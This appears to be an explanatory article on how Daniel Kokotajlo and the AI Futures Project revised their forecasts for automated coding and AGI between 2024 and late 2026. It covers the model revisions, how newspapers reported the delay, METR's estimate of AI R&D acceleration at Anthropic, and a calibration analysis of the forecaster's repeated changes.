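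The AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference into four parts. The largest, about two years, comes from expecting less benefit from AI assistance before coding is fully automated. The April model had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever, but improvements get harder to find. It had also overestimated how much half-capable AIs would help, partly because of the bug in the code. Slower projected growth in companies' compute and staff adds about a year. Accounting for the compute needed for experiments, which extra coding labour cannot replace, adds about another. The last year comes from new estimates of other quantities, including 0.6 years because 80% time horizons grew more slowly than predicted. By the group's own account, fixing the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

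Those figures use Lifland's settings, so they indicate why Kokotajlo's version slowed down but not by how much. Kokotajlo made most of his move before the model came out, reaching "around 2030" in November. The model's intermediate results may still have influenced him, since they led Lifland, his teammate, to change his own median that month.

In his notes of 30 December, he wrote that the model conflicted with his intuition. He felt that full automation of coding could not be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five. But he thought his intuition was probably wrong, and mostly went with the model. He suspected that time horizons had recently accelerated because of the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, and that this expansion would have to slow once reinforcement learning made up most of training compute. His date also depended heavily on how he assumed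 time horizons would grow. Replacing superexponential growth with a plain exponential, with his other settings unchanged, delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If horizons kept doubling every four months, as they recently had, even the plain exponential gave 2030.

As a rough check, he extrapolated AI revenue. Leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and that figure was growing about fourfold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, on the scale of the whole world economy, around the end of 2031. He trusted this estimate less than the model, but it gave the same period.

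He kept the model's median but widened the distribution on both sides, with a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. He also mentioned private information that pointed to somewhat shorter timelines, and expected to shorten his forecast within a few months. In January 2026 his median for TED-AI was December 2030.

### The effect of waiting

A forecaster's median can move later simply because time passes without AGI arriving. If the forecaster gave probability p to AGI arriving before a date that has now passed, the new median is the date by which the old forecast gave a probability of (1 + p)/2. Suppose that, when Kokotajlo's median was 2028, he gave a 3% chance to AGI arriving before 2026. The new median would then be at the 51.5th percentile of his old forecast. If he also gave about 15% to each year around the median, it would move later by about five weeks,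 whereas it actually moved by more than two years.

How far the median moves as years pass without AGI depends on how much probability was on those years. In February 2024 he sketched a distribution with 15% on 2024 and 15% on 2025. Removing both moves its median from mid-2027 to the end of 2029, on no new evidence except the absence of AGI. But by January 2025 that distribution already implied a median of mid-2028, and he was still saying 2027, so he had apparently stopped using it. Even if he had kept 15% on 2025, waiting through that year would have moved a 2028 median by only about six months. Most of the postponement must therefore have come from changes in what he expected, such as those he took from Greenblatt and the new model.

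### What the newspapers reported

People associated Kokotajlo with 2027, the year in the scenario's title, from the start. Douthat (2025) interviewed him for the New York Times in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". After the December model appeared, several newspapers reported in January 2026 that he had delayed his prediction.

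Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast, but the AI Futures Project objected to how news reports measured the delay. The Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post compared the old modal year, 2027, with the new model's output. The Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians. Measuring from mid-2027 to December 2030 makes his forecast seem to have slipped by almost three and a half years. His median in April 2025 was actually mid-2028, so the slip was about two and a half years.

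The same four papers also attributed the date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but it came from Lifland's settings. Lifland's median for TED-AI was January 2035, four years after Kokotajlo's. Some articles implied that the team had originally been confident about 2027. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* was more careful, reporting that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess for fully autonomous coding and that some of the team had expected it later.

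The group accepted part of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new modal year. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default, added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*, and published a table of past forecasts. It also wrote to the publications. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong with its article.

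## How the evidence of 2026 tested the later dates

A scenario as detailed as *AI 2027* can also be used to forecast, by measuring how fast events are moving compared with the story and stretching or shrinking the remaining timeline to match. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) applied this method in February 2026, a few weeks after newspapers reported Kokotajlo's move to 2030.

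### Grading AI 2027

They gave each quantitative prediction a pace multiplier, which is 100% if reality kept up with the scenario and 50% if it moved half as fast. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, and their headline figure was roughly 65%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought this was a worse indicator. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

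| Measure | Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October |
| 80% time horizon | A central run of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

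The result in the last row would be much worse if it were measured against the mistaken graph the team shared in 2025. Time horizons grew at only 0.66 times the pace that graph predicted.

In the scenario, which opens in April 2025, AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027, 21 months later, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. At 65% of that pace, the 21 months become 32, so coding automation arrives around the end of 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, and adjusting for this moved the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's own median for coding automation was 2029 at the time, so the grading already suggested that he had moved it too late.

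One critic objected that the average left out the most important factor, AI speeding up its own development. *AI 2027* depends on this speed-up, or uplift, which by the team's estimate had advanced at only 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo replied that the figure was so low because the team had overestimated uplift when it wrote the scenario. He said uplift had grown at a rate similar to what they had expected, but from a lower starting level. He also noted that AI companies' revenue had risen above the scenario's figures.

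This reply explains the 17%, but uplift was still behind schedule. The team's revised estimates of uplift at the end of 2025 were about what the scenario had predicted for April, roughly eight months earlier. Uplift was also the least certain measure, because nobody could observe it directly.

By July, new data had raised the overall pace to about 75%, and in August the team gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of the increase may have come from the team dropping the old mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench prediction that had missed, rather than from faster progress. At a pace of 75%, AC would arrive in mid-2027.

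### The April revision

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his TED-AI median moved about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project reported two main changes to his inputs. He now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that AC required an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three.

In a simplified calculation, the faster doubling mattered more than the lower requirement. Suppose that AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour, that a working year is 2,000 hours, and that the doubling time stays constant. Reaching a horizon of three working years takes about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Reaching one year takes about 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new rate. The faster doubling therefore saves 19 months, and the lower requirement saves another 6. Kokotajlo's actual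 forecast moved less than this because the full model makes other assumptions about growth.

The evidence for the faster doubling was fairly good. METR's updated time-horizon measurements showed a steeper trend, and three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast growth seen since 2024. In December, Kokotajlo had suspected that the recent pace would not last, but three more months of data made a slowdown look less likely.

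He lowered the required horizon for a more subjective reason: Opus 4.6 impressed him. Opus 4.6 also helped shorten the doubling time, so it affected the forecast twice. This is legitimate only if the model was more useful than its time horizon alone would suggest. Strong sales of coding agents were some evidence that it was. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The team also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting earlier dates for automated AI research than the team did.

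### The uplift model of August

Time horizons had a basic weakness as a guide to AC, because nobody knew which horizon corresponded to it, or whether any finite horizon did. In August, Lifland and colleagues therefore introduced a method that extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the method assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If u₀ is today's uplift, d the doubling time and u* the uplift at AC, the wait is

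t = d × log₂((u* − 1) / (u₀ − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift is 2x today, that its excess over 1x doubles every 5 months, and that uplift will be 20x at AC. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts AC in May 2028.

The evidence for these inputs varied widely. A METR experiment had found an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because many developers had declined to take part if it meant working without AI. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4x in an April survey, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. That implies a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. The date is sensitive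 to these choices:

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Wait | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.5 months | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

Kokotajlo's final AC median was November 2027, half a year earlier than the simple calculation's date. The full model gave an earlier date because it lets uplift accelerate as AI automates more of the work. He then moved the date another month earlier because of the *AI 2027* grading.

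Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating uplift, company revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same date for AC, so he narrowed his distribution slightly. The agreement deserves less weight than he gave it, because he had chosen the inputs for all three methods and they all ran through the same model of AI research. The team acknowledged that it might have chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views, though it had tried to choose them without looking at the results first.

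From August the team also explicitly assumed no deliberate slowdown in its forecasts, which makes comparisons with earlier ones slightly unreliable. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for a slowdown, although some forecasters had assumed there would be none.

### METR's estimate of acceleration

The largest surprise of the year came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*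 (2026) summarises the findings.

The main public evidence was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Before October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year. Afterwards they rose by about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores might be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

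METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-authors combined the two estimates in their November update. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is 0.9 above it, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's August model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, the team reproduced the *AI 2027* trajectory in its model and found that the trajectory did not reach 1.7x until about April 2027. Actual progress was about five months ahead of the scenario on this measure, the one on which it had been furthest behind in February.

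A 1.7x speed-up of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of researchers' labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works through the case in which AI doubles the overall rate. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so if algorithms had supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier growth, they would now have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Using a range of 2 to 3 for algorithms, Cotra got 4x to 9x for labour, and raised this to about 10x because new ideas get harder to find.

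Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, and described the 10x figure as very uncertain. The figure is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported informally, but far above the 2x coding uplift that Kokotajlo assumed in August. As a rough illustration, starting the August formula from 10x in November would bring AC forward to April 2027.

The evidence is hard to check because, as METR reported, Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The benchmark trend is public, but METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are largely not. The 1.7x figure therefore depends on METR's judgement. It also depends on which benchmark estimate one accepts, since applying the same 80% to the 1.4 from all developers' models gives only about 1.3x.

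### The November revision

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast. All the authors, including Kokotajlo, now expected SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. The authors named METR's assessment as their biggest single source of evidence, and used several methods to extrapolate from recent progress:

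| Method | Median or projected date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments | July 2027, or September with uncertain inputs |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
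| Extending the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date is the least convincing. To get it, the team discarded the great majority of the model's runs and kept those that matched a result that was very unlikely under the model. If the model was wrong about something basic, the remaining runs may be wrong too. The team had several hypotheses about what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The other methods are simpler and mostly leave out further speed-up from automation, but most still give dates in 2027. These methods are not independent, since several rely on data from Anthropic.

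### Doubts about the acceleration

In spring 2026, Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether AI progress was accelerating. Anthropic's Mythos model might be a jump, but it was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. METR later said it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, which responds to Todd's point about compute. By October, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) had compared many groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months and found that most, including Todd's own, had been too slow.

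Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the November revision but thought some people were overreacting, and he put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) also criticised forecasters for being surprised at all. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had estimated in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that the speed-up was at least 1.5x. Greenblatt, whose analysis had helped persuade Kokotajlo to lengthen his timelines in 2025, had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026.

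### Whether so many revisions count against him

A forecaster should respond to evidence, so frequent revision is not a fault in itself, but the revisions should not be predictable. If Kokotajlo gives AGI by the end of 2027 a 20% chance today and expects to give it 30% next month, he should say 30% now. This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, but not to a median.

A fairer test of his record is therefore his probability of AGI by the end of 2027. He rarely stated it directly, but his other figures constrain it:

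| Date of forecast | Chance of AGI by the end of 2027 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 55% | Sum of his yearly probabilities |
| January 2025 | 50% or slightly more | Median in 2027 |
| April 2025 | Below 50% | Median in 2028 |
| August 2025 | Further below 50% | Median at the end of 2029 |
| January 2026 | About 20% | Interpolated between 9% by the end of 2026 and 50% by December 2030 |
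| April 2026 | Below 50%, but probably higher than in January | Median around mid-2029 |
| August 2026 | Below 50% | Even SAR had a median at the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | 35% to 65% | The team's range |

Kokotajlo's probability fell by more than half and then returned to about where it started. The fall may be partly due to a stricter definition of AGI, since he hadn't defined the term in early 2024. The assumption that nobody slows AI down may explain some of the recovery.

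The sum of the squared changes in probability is one way to judge whether this is too much movement. If a forecaster starts at probability p and never revises predictably, that sum should average p(1 − p) by the time the answer is known. Starting from 55%, that is about 0.25. A fall to 20% and a rise to 50% already add up to 0.35² + 0.30² ≈ 0.21, and the question is still open. That is a lot of movement for no gain in certainty. But the 20% is only an interpolation, and picking the lowest point afterwards exaggerates the total.

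From February 2025 to January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his date later four times in a row, and then earlier three times in a row. Such runs can mean that a forecaster reacts too slowly and takes several steps to absorb one piece of evidence. But this pattern could easily be chance, because if a coin toss decided the direction of each move, seven moves would include at most one reversal about 11% of the time. The four moves to later dates were also not fully separate, since "around 2030" in November 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026 were nearly the same forecast.

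Kokotajlo's notes from December 2025 are more direct evidence that he reacted slowly. In them he said he expected to shorten his timelines within a few months, and he did so in April. Waiting could make sense if he thought his date would probably move slightly earlier but might move much later. Otherwise, he should have shortened his timelines at once. Mowshowitz's criticism also applies to him, to the extent that Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.5x was already good evidence of acceleration.

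The revisions also raise doubts about whether his confidence was justified. In August he narrowed his distribution because three methods agreed, and less than three months later he accepted an estimate that his model had given less than a 4% chance. This could be chance, and METR's estimate may turn out to be too high. But if the estimate is roughly right, his August forecast was too narrow as well as too late.
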